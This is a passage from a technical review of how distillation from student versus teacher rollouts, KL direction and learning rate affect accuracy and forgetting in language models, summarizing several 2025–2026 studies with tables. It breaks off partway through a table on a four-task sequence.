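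The collapse occurred in a single run, and TRD has done well elsewhere. In math, Jiang and colleagues found that it had the best average accuracy of the methods they compared, both with a separate teacher and in self-distillation. It also solved 9 of 23 very hard questions that Qwen3-8B had failed in all 16 attempts before training, nearly twice as many as the best competing method that used a token-by-token KL loss. On programming problems, *TISD* reports that TRD raised average accuracy over three models from 29.4 to 41.8 percent, while self-distillation on the students' own rollouts raised it to 49.2 percent.

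In that team's own method, the student writes most of the text. In a failed rollout, the teacher replaces one token where the two models disagree most, and the student writes the rest. On failed programming answers by Qwen3-8B, this produced a correct solution 9.9 percent of the time, versus 1.7 percent when the student kept its own token and rewrote the ending. With a 1.7-billion-parameter student, both rates were 1.5 percent. Training on the resulting text gave an average accuracy of 50.4 percent, 1.2 points above self-distillation on unmodified student rollouts.

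### Teachers from another model family

Separately developed models can also differ in how they reason and how long their responses are. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter math model, Qwen2.5-Math, with two teachers: the 7-billion-parameter model of the same family and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a general model that reasons at length before answering. They first measured how much each teacher differed from the student.

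| | Same-family teacher | Other-family teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL on student text | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Same most probable token as the student (%) | 88.9 | 83.9 |
| Teacher's mean response length (tokens) | 1,083 | 3,946 |

The student's responses averaged 1,115 tokens. Training it on its own rollouts with reverse KL worked steadily with the same-family teacher. With the other teacher, accuracy collapsed, gradients spiked, and the average response grew from about 1,200 tokens to the 8,192-token limit within 38 to 55 steps.

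Liu and colleagues trace the instability to the per-token reward of reverse KL. If the student gives a token probability 0.5, the reward is at most 0.69, but it is −13.1 if the teacher gives that token a probability of one in a million. When the teacher's distribution is far from the student's, a few such penalties can outweigh everything else in an update, and they provide little information about what the student should write instead.

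Liu and colleagues tested whether noise from the one-token estimate caused the runaway growth in response length by computing reverse KL with the student's 100 most probable tokens. Responses still grew to the limit. Forward KL on student rollouts kept them at about 1,200 to 1,300 tokens, so changing the loss was enough to prevent the growth without any teacher rollouts.

The method, TGPO, combines RL with forward KL on the student's own text. It uses only the teacher's most probable token at each prefix and reduces the weight of this guidance to zero by step 200 of 300. The table gives average accuracy on six math benchmarks for students of two sizes, with the teacher from the other model family.

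| Training | Rollouts | 1.5-billion-parameter student (%) | 7-billion-parameter student (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 16.0 | 19.0 |
| SFT | Teacher | | 39.5 |
| Reverse KL | Student | 16.2 | 25.7 |
| RL | Student | 32.2 | 43.4 |
| RL with reverse KL | Student | 4.7 | 41.7 |
| TGPO (RL with forward KL) | Student | 33.5 | 45.6 |

For the larger student, SFT on about 35,000 correct teacher responses beat reverse KL on student rollouts by 13.8 points. The two runs also differed in loss, learning rate and amount of training, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of teacher text. TGPO's lead over SFT is equally hard to interpret because SFT had no RL stage. TGPO beat RL alone by only 1.3 and 2.2 points, so the rewards produced most of its improvement.

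The remedy differs from the one for base-nine math because the teacher's guidance failed in a different way. In the base-nine and compass tasks, the teacher struggled to apply the new rule after text that followed the old one, so changing the KL direction helped much less than switching to teacher rollouts. The other-family teacher could still give useful guidance on the student's text, where it gave its preferred token an average probability of 94 percent, but reverse KL turned its disagreement with the student into extreme penalties. A developer can check for the first problem before training by measuring how often the teacher predicts the correct next step after a typical student mistake.

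## Why might learning from its own rollouts make a student forget less?

An update that teaches a student a new task also changes its answers to unrelated prompts, because the same weights produce both. Developers seldom have data on everything the model could already do, so they can't check each update against all of it. The argument for student rollouts is that they keep these changes small. Most of the evidence comes from comparisons of RL with SFT rather than from distillation.

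### Two ways to change a model less

One argument is that a student's own rollouts produce smaller updates. Under the SFT loss, the gradient on the logit of the next token $y_n$ is $\pi_S(y_n)-1$, which is −0.1 if the student gives that token a probability of 0.9 and −0.99 if the probability is 0.01. Another model's text contains more tokens to which the student assigns low probability, so it tends to produce larger gradients. On text that the student samples itself, the SFT gradients also cancel on average, because each token appears as often as its probability implies. Training then changes the student systematically only if something selects among the samples, such as a filter for correct answers.

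In distillation, the size of an update depends on how much the teacher and student disagree, whichever of them wrote the text. They may disagree less on text the student wrote, as they did before training in the CoRD experiments, and this would make the updates smaller.

The other argument applies when a prompt has several good answers. Suppose a model gives correct answer A 30 percent of the time, correct answer B 10 percent of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. If we keep only its correct answers, 75 percent are A and 25 percent are B. A model with this distribution is always right, and its KL divergence from the original is 0.92 nats. A model that copies a demonstrator who always writes B is also always right, but its KL divergence from the original is 2.30 nats. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove that keeping only a model's correct answers gives the always-correct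 distribution closest to the original.

RL with a pass-or-fail reward repeats this filtering many times. In theory it ends at the always-correct model closest to the starting point, but the proof assumes a kind of model family that generally doesn't include neural networks.

This argument applies only partly to distillation. RL rewards any correct answer, whereas a distillation loss trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities. A student that matches its teacher everywhere ends up with the same output distribution whichever model wrote the rollouts. The source of the rollouts matters when training stops early or the student can't match the teacher. In those cases, reverse KL lets the student keep an answer it already gives, as long as the teacher also assigns that answer a high probability.

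### Does RL forget less than SFT?

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on math, chemistry questions and software-tool calls, using the same prompts for RL and SFT. The RL runs used GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each prompt and scores each one relative to the rest of the group. For SFT, they collected correct answers from stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 for math and GPT-4o for chemistry. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best tradeoffs between accuracy on the new task and scores on six general benchmarks. As accuracy on the new task rose, the benchmark scores stayed almost unchanged with RL but fell with SFT, most sharply for the math task.

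RL also penalizes wrong answers, which SFT does not. Two more methods were tried on chemistry to see whether this explained the gap between them. One gave correct responses a weight of 1 and wrong ones a weight of 0, which amounts to SFT on the student's own fresh correct answers. It behaved much like GRPO. The other, SimPO, pushed the student away from wrong answers but used other models' text throughout, and it behaved much like SFT. The penalties therefore don't explain the gap. But the SFT runs also differed from the RL runs in using a single stored answer per prompt and in trying learning rates almost twice as high.

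In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The target tasks were following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and Countdown, a puzzle where the model combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. After training each model on one task, they tested it on the other two, as well as on competition math and two safety datasets. SFT used correct responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. REINFORCE is an older and simpler RL algorithm that doesn't compare responses within a group. Each cell gives acquisition, then retention in parentheses, both in points.

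| Model | Target task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | +25.2 (−27.8) | +17.8 (−7.7) | +18.4 (−3.4) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | +11.1 (−38.5) | +8.6 (+0.1) | +14.6 (+0.2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | +25.5 (−36.4) | +7.5 (+0.8) | +60.4 (+0.5) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | IFEval | +24.2 (−5.6) | +5.7 (−2.9) | +17.0 (−0.2) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MMLU | +9.4 (−14.6) | +6.4 (+0.6) | +8.4 (−0.2) |
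| Qwen2.5 7B | Countdown | +10.4 (−29.2) | +11.9 (+0.1) | +29.2 (+0.3) |

REINFORCE usually learned less than GRPO but forgot about as little, so comparing responses within a group doesn't explain why earlier abilities are preserved. RL often includes a KL penalty for moving away from the initial model, but removing it made little difference except for Llama models on IFEval.

SFT could do severe damage. AlpacaEval tests conversation by measuring how often a model's answers beat GPT-4's. The Llama model won 41.6 percent of the time before training on Countdown, 0.0 percent after SFT and 42.0 percent after RL. This suggests that the SFT model had stopped answering ordinary questions in a usable form, though it may still have had the knowledge to answer them. *RL's Razor* tested for deeper changes by measuring how similarly the original and trained models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs.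 On a scale where 1 means no change, the RL model scored 0.94 and an SFT model with similar new-task accuracy scored 0.56.

### Does distance from the original model predict forgetting?

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal propose that forgetting depends on the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured only on the new task's prompts. If so, developers could predict forgetting without testing old abilities.

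The first test used a small image network that could train to convergence. The network learned to recognize clothing and to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. For an even digit, any even number counted as a correct answer. The network was then trained further on the digits alone and tested on how well it still recognized clothing. Most SFT runs used arbitrary correct labels, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one, while RL rewarded any correct answer.

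Across roughly 500 models and checkpoints per method, a quadratic curve in the KL divergence explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, while measures of weight change explained at most 58 percent. In the language models, a quadratic curve in the KL divergence explained 71 percent.

The team also calculated the correct labels closest to the original network's own predictions, and SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than RL. SFT on answers generated by an RL-trained network matched RL's tradeoff between learning and forgetting. In both cases the student didn't write its own training examples, but it forgot little because the target was close to its starting point. This suggests that a teacher can supply the rollouts without causing much forgetting if it stays close to the student, at least when the student is a small classifier that makes one prediction per input.

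Chen, Razin and colleagues found a weaker relationship. The correlation between KL and forgetting across their smaller models, methods and tasks was 0.52, so a linear fit would explain only about 27 percent of the variation. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model reached a KL of 70.6 nats from its starting point during RL on Countdown and forgot nothing. After SFT on its own earlier answers to MMLU questions, its KL was only 39.3 nats, but it lost 34.6 points. They estimated the KL from only 100 examples, and the tasks differ in how much KL a given change in behavior produces. Even so, one KL threshold wouldn't work for all tasks.

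### How recent must the student's text be?

The SFT text in these comparisons came from another model and stayed fixed during training. Chen, Razin and colleagues separated these two factors by also training on correct responses that the student had written before training. On average over the three tasks and the two smallest models, scores on other tasks fell by 21.2 points after SFT on the larger model's responses, 17.2 after SFT on the student's own stored responses, and 0.6 after GRPO. On MMLU, both students lost more points from training on their own stored responses than from training on the larger model's.

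Familiar text alone is therefore not enough, and the student seems to need text that is updated as it trains. Students of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters that wrote new responses at the start of each epoch (a pass through the training prompts) roughly matched or exceeded the accuracy of conventional SFT and forgot little or nothing. These runs used the same kind of loss as training on stored responses, so they are the paper's cleanest evidence for the value of fresh text. However, they continued for more rounds, until they reached SFT's accuracy. Students trained with a variant that takes less compute, SFT on responses saved from an earlier RL run, forgot only slightly more than with RL.

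Thinking Machines Lab found that training a model even on its own unselected answers can make it worse. The lab had Qwen3-32B answer a broad set of chat prompts, then trained it on those answers with SFT. The model's instruction-following score fell at every practical learning rate. The average gradient is zero at the start, but each batch is a finite sample, so it still produces an update. The lab suggests that these random updates move the model away from the version that wrote the answers, so the answers become off-policy.

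Distillation from a frozen copy of the student avoids this problem. While the student and the copy are identical, every token's reward under reverse KL is zero, so the student doesn't change. If the student drifts, training it to match the copy pulls it back. This works because the student is compared with the copy's probabilities instead of with a single sampled token.

### Learning three tasks in a row

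Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, tested on-policy distillation itself. Their method, SDFT, is a form of self-distillation with privileged context. The teacher is a slowly updated copy of the student that sees an expert's answer to the question. On a tool-calling task, Qwen2.5-7B solved 42 percent of problems without a demonstration and all of them when given the relevant one. The model with the demonstration in its prompt was 0.68 nats from the original model, whereas a model trained with SFT on the demonstrations was 1.26 nats away.

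The table compares SDFT with SFT on the same demonstrations, and with SFT followed by a recovery stage. In that stage, the student trained on its own responses to general prompts, with the original model as the teacher. Retention is the change in the average score on six general benchmarks, which was 65.5 percent before training.

| New task | SFT | SFT, then recovery | SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | +34.1 (−12.1) | +33.9 (−5.3) | +38.1 (−1.0) |
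| Tool calls | +20.3 (−9.5) | +20.2 (−1.8) | +27.7 (−0.1) |
| Medical questions | +5.4 (−5.3) | +5.5 (−2.9) | +10.1 (−0.1) |

Scores on some individual benchmarks fell more than the averages did. After SDFT on chemistry, the instruction-following score fell from 74.3 to 66.8 percent, though SFT lowered it to 35.3 percent.

The team then trained one model on all three tasks in sequence. With SDFT, the model kept its accuracy on each earlier task while learning the next, whereas with SFT, accuracy on each task fell as soon as training on the next one began.

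SDFT differs from SFT in more than the source of the rollouts. Its targets are full probability distributions from a model close to the student, and the teacher changes during training. The paper's derivation uses reverse KL, but training uses forward KL because it worked best in practice. The reported settings were those with the highest accuracy on the new task, which may favor more aggressive SFT runs that also forget more.

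In a closer comparison from the paper, the student trained on stored text from the same kind of teacher, with either SFT or a KL loss. Both versions learned the tool-calling task less well than the SDFT student. This comparison measured how well the students learned the task, so it doesn't show whether teacher text causes more forgetting. In the base-nine study described earlier, which also used self-distillation, the rollout source hardly affected retention.

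A target close to the student also helps when the demonstrations are short. Olmo-3-7B-Think, which reasons at length before answering, was trained on medical questions with demonstrations that contained no reasoning. SFT shortened its responses from 4,612 to 3,273 tokens on average and lowered its accuracy from 31.2 to 23.5 percent. SDFT shortened them only to 4,180 tokens and raised accuracy to 43.7 percent, because the teacher reasoned in the student's usual style.

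Staying close to the original model also limits what the student can learn. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues had difficulty using SDFT to make a model that answers directly reason at length first. They also found that a 3-billion-parameter model learned chemistry less well with SDFT than with SFT, which they attribute to its weaker ability to learn from a demonstration in its prompt.

### Restoring what document training damaged

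Distillation can also repair forgetting after it has happened. Thinking Machines Lab wanted an assistant that knew the company's internal documents and still followed instructions well. It trained Qwen3-8B with SFT, either on the documents alone or on a mixture of the documents and the model's own earlier responses to general chat prompts. It then ran on-policy distillation on the same kind of chat prompts, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher.

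| Training | Company knowledge (%) | Instruction following (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 85 |
| Documents only | 43 | 45 |
| 70% documents, 30% chat | 36 | 79 |
| 70% documents, 30% chat, then on-policy distillation | 41 | 83 |

The distillation stage recovered most of the lost instruction following and raised the knowledge score by 5 points, though it used no company documents. No mixture of documents and chat data kept instruction following at its original level. Training only a LoRA adapter taught the model less about the documents and still caused forgetting. When the lab took the chat data from the larger Qwen3-32B instead of from the model itself, the model lost more of its chat ability, which supports the view that a model's own text is safer to train on.

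The recovery stage differed from the document training in its prompts, loss and target as well as its rollouts. The lab didn't try recovery on rollouts from the original model, so the result doesn't show that the student had to train on its own rollouts. Training on general prompts with the original model as the teacher may have been enough. The recovery column in the SDFT table comes from the same procedure. Recovery lowered the new-task score by at most 0.2 points, but it left the model 1.8 to 5.3 points below its original benchmark average.

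### What is each loss aiming for?

Some theorists trace forgetting to the goal of training. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, describe a model as a mixture of an old behavior, with weight $\beta$, and a new one, with weight $1-\beta$. In the simplest case, the two behaviors never produce the same output and the model can already produce both perfectly, so only $\beta$ can change. Forward KL on examples of the new behavior alone is then

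$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{new}}\,\|\,q_\beta)=\log\frac{1}{1-\beta}$$

This is 1.39 when the old behavior has a weight of 0.75, 0.69 when the weight is 0.5, and zero only when the old behavior is gone. They compare it with reverse KL toward a target in which the old behavior keeps a weight of $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q_\beta\,\|\,p_\alpha)=\beta\,\big(\log\beta-\log\alpha\big)+(1-\beta)\,\big(\log(1-\beta)-\log(1-\alpha)\big)$$

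This loss is lowest at $\beta=\alpha$, so the model keeps the right share of the old behavior. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan credit reverse KL with avoiding the collapse.

But the comparison changes the target along with the direction of the KL. Forward KL toward the same mixed target is also lowest at $\beta=\alpha$. They show this when they mix old examples into the training data, and forward KL then preserves exactly the share of old examples in the mixture. Reverse KL toward the new behavior alone would be infinite for any $\beta$ above zero, so minimizing it would remove the old behavior too. In this model, the old behavior is preserved because it is part of the target. In the Thinking Machines experiment, it was part of the target because the original model was the teacher.

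Reverse KL on the model's own samples can also miss old behavior that has become rare. If the model produces the old behavior 1 percent of the time, a batch of 64 samples has a 53 percent chance of containing none of it, and that update then accounts only for the new behavior. Drawing each sample from old examples 10 percent of the time, and correcting the loss so that its average stays the same, lowers the chance to 0.06 percent.

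The mixture idea comes from Chen, Razin and colleagues, who used it in a simulation with bell curves. When the model had a single curve that had to stretch or move to reach the new task, it forgot less with forward KL than with reverse KL, losing 0.64 of its overlap with the old task against 0.70. When it had two curves, one of them free to move, it lost 0.12 with forward KL and almost nothing with reverse KL. In the two-curve comparison, forward KL used 15 times the learning rate, because at the lower rate the model failed to learn the new task. The model also began to forget with reverse KL as the new task moved further away.

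These models contain no prompts, so the old and new behaviors are competing answers to the same question, but a language model usually forgets how to answer questions other than those it is training on. RL without a KL penalty is also hard to explain this way. Nothing in its target preserves old behavior, yet it forgot little in both sets of experiments.

*Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what a student should learn from several teachers. Forward KL, which the paper pairs with teacher-generated text, leads to a weighted average of the teachers' probabilities. Reverse KL, paired with student-generated text, leads to their weighted geometric mean, rescaled to sum to one. This is relevant to forgetting because the student's original model can be counted as one of the teachers.

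Suppose a question has ten possible answers. An expert teacher with a weight of 0.9 gives the right answer 99 percent of the time, and a teacher with a weight of 0.1 picks at random. The weighted average of the two teachers' distributions gives the right answer 90.1 percent of the time. Their weighted geometric mean, which is the optimum for reverse KL, gives it 98.0 percent of the time, so reverse KL preserves more of the expert's skill. This advantage disappears if the expert is right less than about 76 percent of the time.

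A teacher that is confidently wrong reverses the result. If the second teacher gives the right answer a probability of $10^{-20}$, the geometric mean falls to 38 percent, while the average stays at 89.1 percent. A whole response can have a probability this low if it contains just 20 tokens with a probability of 0.1 each.

Minimizing reverse KL over whole responses can also fail when responses are long. Di and colleagues give an example with two teachers. The expert picks the right first token 99 percent of the time and is then confident about later tokens, but becomes completely uncertain if the first token is wrong. The other teacher is always uncertain. The geometric mean of the teachers favors openings that leave many continuations possible, so its probability for the right first token falls to 85 percent for 40-token responses and below half at 68 tokens. The arithmetic mean stays at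 94.1 percent. Conventional on-policy distillation should avoid this failure because it treats each prefix as fixed. A student flexible enough to minimize its loss would combine the teachers one token at a time and pick the right first token 98 percent of the time at any response length.

The theory pairs each KL direction with one source of text, so it can't show which of the two causes a difference. It also assumes that a teacher is drawn at random in every round, so the student keeps revisiting old skills, whereas in continual learning the earlier tasks usually don't return.

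*Learning without Overwriting* (Uemura and Suzuki, 2026) studies tasks learned one after another. It represents reasoning as a path through a network of states, where a few difficult steps matter and the rest are routine. Self-distillation with a hint about the difficult steps updates the model only at those states. SFT on a complete solution updates every state along the path, including routine steps that an earlier task uses differently. Uemura and Suzuki prove that SFT can overwrite the earlier task, while self-distillation preserves it but also leaves some of the model's original mistakes in place.

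In their test with Qwen3-1.7B, which learned algebra and then probability, self-distillation preserved the model's algebra performance, while SFT caused it to drop sharply. The self-distillation run also capped how far the hint could move the teacher, which limits change whichever model writes the text. The proof assumes that each step has its own parameters and that tasks conflict only in the routine steps. In a real language model, all steps share weights, so an update at one step can affect the others.

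## Is it the rollouts that prevent forgetting, or the learning rate and the loss?

Most comparisons that credit student rollouts with less forgetting are between RL and SFT, which also differ in their training signal and often in their learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. In distillation, a researcher can change the source of the rollouts while keeping the teacher, the loss and the learning rate the same. Piskorz and colleagues did this, and also varied the loss and the learning rate separately.

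### Changing one factor at a time

The students were a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and their teachers were models from the same families with 8 and 7 billion parameters, respectively. The three tasks were medical questions, science questions and Countdown puzzles with three numbers. The team first trained a separate teacher for each task. The Llama teachers solved 85.5 percent of the medical questions, 67.5 percent of the science questions and 99.0 percent of the puzzles.

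Each student then trained for 150 steps on its own rollouts or the teacher's, with forward or reverse KL over the full vocabulary, at a learning rate of $1\times10^{-5}$ or $5\times10^{-5}$. This gives eight configurations per task, each run with three seeds.

The rollout source hardly affected the best accuracy, which averaged 72 percent over the three tasks with student rollouts and 73 percent with teacher rollouts. The loss mattered more. Forward KL gave between 71 and 73 percent with either source and at either learning rate, while reverse KL ranged from 35 to 72 percent.

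The next table shows how much each Llama student changed in other ways. Each range covers all four combinations of rollout source and loss.

| | Learning rate $1\times10^{-5}$ | Learning rate $5\times10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the mean of seven general benchmarks (points) | at most 1.3 either way | −11.2 to −14.0 |
| Weights that stayed almost the same (%) | 85.3 to 89.6 | 51.9 to 60.0 |

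Every student trained at the higher learning rate lost more than 11 points, whichever model generated its rollouts. With forward KL, the lower rate avoided nearly all of this drop and reached about the same accuracy on the new task. Across six learning rates on Countdown, forgetting grew steadily with the rate, and teacher rollouts caused slightly less of it than student rollouts in nearly every matched pair.

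Some scores fell by more than the average. At the higher learning rate, scores dropped sharply on general knowledge, programming, instruction following and emotional understanding, while scores on two benchmarks, for truthfulness and social bias, rose slightly in most configurations. Most of the decline came in the first 50 steps, so stopping a run early would not have prevented it.

The Qwen students showed the same pattern, and their general scores rose a little at the lower learning rate. In another Qwen experiment, run with a single seed, rollouts that favored the student's habits caused more forgetting at the higher rate.

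### Why the learning rate has such a large effect

All the students trained with Adam, the standard optimizer for language models. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and divides it by the gradient's typical recent size. Doubling every gradient therefore leaves the update almost the same, and the learning rate largely determines how far each weight moves at each step. This weakens the argument that student rollouts protect earlier abilities by producing smaller gradients.

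Piskorz and colleagues use this property to explain why, without gradient clipping, reverse KL learned the task much less well but forgetting still depended mainly on the learning rate. Their main runs used clipping, which scales down any gradient above a fixed size. Without it, one huge gradient can push the weights in a poor direction and also raise Adam's estimate of the typical gradient size, which shrinks the corrections that follow. The student then learns badly without moving far from its starting point. Student rollouts didn't protect against forgetting without clipping either, since students trained on them with forward KL had particularly low general scores.

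*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) also treats forgetting as an optimization problem, rather than a result of the model running out of room for new knowledge. It links long pretraining to "sharper" models, whose loss changes more for the same small change in weights. Such models learn new things and forget old ones more readily, so a learning rate that is safe for one model may be harmful for another.

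Another supposed benefit of on-policy training is that it leaves more of the model's weights unchanged, a property called update sparsity. The evidence came from a 2025 study by Mukherjee and colleagues, who compared public models before and after training. Piskorz and colleagues looked up how developers had trained those models. The median learning rate was $5\times10^{-6}$ for the SFT models and a tenth of that, $5\times10^{-7}$, for the RL and preference-trained models. Six of the ten RL and preference-trained models had trained on stored responses, so their sparse updates can't have come from fresh student rollouts.

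In the controlled runs, teacher rollouts gave updates at least as sparse as student rollouts in every matched pair. The team counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by less than $10^{-6}$. A threshold a hundred times lower gave similar results, so most of the weights counted as unchanged probably didn't move at all. Rounding could explain this. In a common 16-bit number format, a weight near 0.01 can change only in steps of about 0.00006, so an update of 0.00001 rounds to zero, while one of 0.00005 rounds up to a full step. If the students' weights were in such a format, sparsity would depend mostly on the learning rate.

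### Mixing the two models' text

To see how sensitive each loss is to the rollouts, Piskorz and colleagues also generated text that lay between the two models or beyond them. They combined the next-token probabilities as

$$\pi_\lambda(v)\;\propto\;\pi_S(v)^{(1+\lambda)/2}\;\pi_T(v)^{(1-\lambda)/2}$$

The teacher generates the text at $\lambda=-1$ and the student at $\lambda=1$. Between these values, the formula gives the same kind of geometric mean as CoRD, whose usual setting corresponds to $\lambda=-0.2$. Outside this range, it exaggerates one model's preferences. A cap prevents this from raising the odds of one token over another more than threefold, and only tokens that are already plausible under the favored model get the boost.

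The table applies this to the three tokens from the CoRD example.

| $\lambda$ | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (exaggerated teacher) | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| −1 (teacher) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0 (midpoint) | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| 1 (student) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 (exaggerated student) | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.07 |

On Countdown, forward KL gave more than 80 percent accuracy across this range, and at the lower learning rate it varied by only 5.2 points. At that rate, reverse KL did well with text close to the student's own but got worse as the text became more like the teacher's. At the higher rate, reverse KL was unstable across the range and sometimes collapsed. Forgetting again depended much more on the learning rate than on $\lambda$.

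This fits the gradient formulas given earlier. Because forward-KL gradients are bounded, Piskorz and colleagues could prove that a small change in the rollouts causes at most a proportionally small change in the average update. No such guarantee exists for reverse KL. If one response in a hundred contains a prefix where the student is split evenly between two tokens and the teacher gives one of them almost no probability, that response can dominate the update. The proof covers only a single update, not the student at the end of training.

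Sampling temperature had a similar effect. In the main runs, teacher text was sampled at temperature 0.5 and student text at 1.0, which could have favored one source. Swapping the two temperatures changed forward-KL accuracy on the medical task by at most 0.3 points at the lower learning rate. Reverse-KL accuracy on teacher text rose from 5.7 to 27.0 percent, though it varied widely between seeds. The more varied teacher text probably contained more of the mistakes the student was likely to make.

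Runs that end with similar scores can train very differently. When the Llama student trained on its own rollouts with forward KL, its text became largely incoherent between steps 10 and 20. The KL was still low because the teacher was almost as uncertain as the student about the next token in this text, and both were close to choosing at random from the whole vocabulary. The student could therefore learn little from most of the response, and the useful guidance was in the first tokens. As the student improved there, the teacher's predictions became informative a little further on, and the coherent part of the response grew. Similarly, in the secret-code experiment described earlier, a student had to learn the first character before it could start on the second. The students here recovered, probably because their responses were short and the teacher's usual answers were not too hard for them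 to reach.

### What student rollouts did improve

Student rollouts had a clear advantage on harder problems. Students trained on three-number Countdown were tested on a four-number version without further training. Those trained on text close to their own had 10 to 15 percent higher pass@k than those trained on teacher text, with either loss. Qwen students showed the same trend at the lower learning rate.

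This lead didn't reliably last. When the Llama students were trained with RL on four-number puzzles for 300 steps, some of those that had learned from teacher text finished with the highest rewards, although they had started near zero. Students distilled with reverse KL at the lower learning rate improved quickly and then collapsed. These rewards come from the training puzzles, not a separate test.

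Student rollouts also limited the transfer of habits unrelated to the task, but only with reverse KL. Piskorz and colleagues told a 3-billion-parameter teacher to reason in Spanish while it taught science questions to a student that normally answers in English. GPT-5 then labeled the language of 1,000 responses from each student. The student trained on its own rollouts with reverse KL kept answering mostly in English. The other three students, trained on teacher rollouts, with forward KL, or both, switched to Spanish.

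This probably happens because the teacher still gives English words a fair probability when a response begins in English. Reverse KL lets the student concentrate its probability on those words and give little to the Spanish alternatives. The same tendency to follow a text's existing convention made student rollouts less effective in the base-nine study, where the goal was to change the student's old habit. The tendency helps when the developer wants the student to learn the teacher's answers but not its habits. The Spanish experiment used one run per configuration.

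A last experiment used longer responses. A math model with 1.5 billion parameters taught a general model of the same size, and its solutions averaged 622 tokens, against 94 to 135 for the Llama teachers in the main tests. Student rollouts did better than teacher rollouts on average, and student rollouts with reverse KL at the lower learning rate did best. The differences were modest. The student solved 53.1 percent of the MATH-500 problems before training, and the trained students' best scores ranged from 53.3 to 59.0 percent. Each configuration was run once, and its best checkpoint was picked by its score on the test itself, which favors runs with erratic scores. The learning rate still determined forgetting, as the general score stayed near 41.4 percent at the lower rate and fell to between 33.7 and 35.9 percent at the higher one.

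The controlled study therefore covers the conditions in which student rollouts should help least. Its students have at most 1.5 billion parameters, and most of its responses are a few hundred tokens or shorter, so mistakes have little chance to compound. Its conclusion about accuracy may not hold for long reasoning, but its conclusion about forgetting has more support, because forgetting also varied with the learning rate in the longer experiment.

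### Larger models and gentler SFT

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, revisited the experiments in which SFT had caused far more forgetting than RL or self-distillation. They trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters using SFT at lower learning rates and with smaller batches. Smaller batches give more updates in the same two passes through the data, so the model can still learn the task in small steps.

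On tool calls with Qwen2.5-7B, the gentler SFT run scored 1.03 points lower on the new task than the aggressive one, a difference of one problem out of 97, but 9.27 points higher on general abilities. The worst case for SFT in the study by Chen, Razin and colleagues was Llama 3.1 8B trained on MMLU, which lost 38.5 points on other tasks. With different settings, SFT matched RL's accuracy on MMLU and lost almost nothing on other tasks.

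Most earlier comparisons either chose each method's settings by accuracy on the new task alone or used one fixed recipe. Joshi and colleagues instead choose the settings with the highest sum of the gain on the new task and the change on general benchmarks. Another of their rules selects the settings with the highest gain on the new task among those that keep the loss of earlier abilities within a set limit. Under these rules, SFT was competitive with SDFT, the self-distillation method of Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues that trains on student rollouts. SDFT was less sensitive to its settings, but it forgot a lot at some settings that gave good accuracy on the new task.

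The result also held when the model learned chemistry and then tool calls. An SFT model trained with a low learning rate in the second stage kept its chemistry and general scores about as well as the SDFT model did. An aggressive second stage reached 64.26 percent on tool calls, but the model lost much of its chemistry performance. The tool-call test is so small that it was used both to choose settings and to report results, which may inflate the scores of all the methods somewhat.

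Davion and Rui (2026), in *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, ran the opposite check, keeping student rollouts and a low learning rate fixed while varying the hints given to a frozen teacher. They used Qwen2.5-7B and nine kinds of hint on each of three tasks, from full solutions to rewordings of the question, and trained 27 LoRA adapters at a learning rate of $1\times10^{-5}$. The mean per-token KL from the original model ranged from 0.02 to 4.10 nats, but the mean score on five general benchmarks never changed by more than 3.0 points.

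Across the 27 runs, the rank correlation between this KL and the change in general scores was only −0.19, or −0.48 when Davion and Rui summed the KL over each response. This is a much weaker link than *RL's Razor* found between KL and forgetting. But forgetting varied little across the runs, so there was little variation for KL to explain, and each configuration had a single seed.

### Four tasks in a row

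Student rollouts did not prevent severe forgetting in a longer sequence of tasks. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared RL with GRPO to SDPO, a form of self-distillation in which the teacher sees a correct solution to the problem. Both methods train on the student's own rollouts. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model learned math, science, tool calls and coding, in that order.

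The table gives the model's accuracy on AIME, the math test, and its mean score on ten benchmarks after each stage. The frozen teacher is the model before training. The moving teacher shifts 5 percent of the way toward the student after every step.

| Last task learned | RL, AIME (%) | Frozen teacher, AIME (%) | Moving teacher, AIME (%) | RL, mean (%) | Frozen teacher, mean (%) | Moving teacher, mean (%) |
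|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.71 | 32.71 | 32.71 | 61.60 | 61.60 | 61.60 |
| Math | 44.67 | 56.42 | 34.38 | 64.47 | 64.26 | 60.64 |
| Science | 54.88 | 49.29 | 21.25 | 66.89 | 66.97 | 55.31 |
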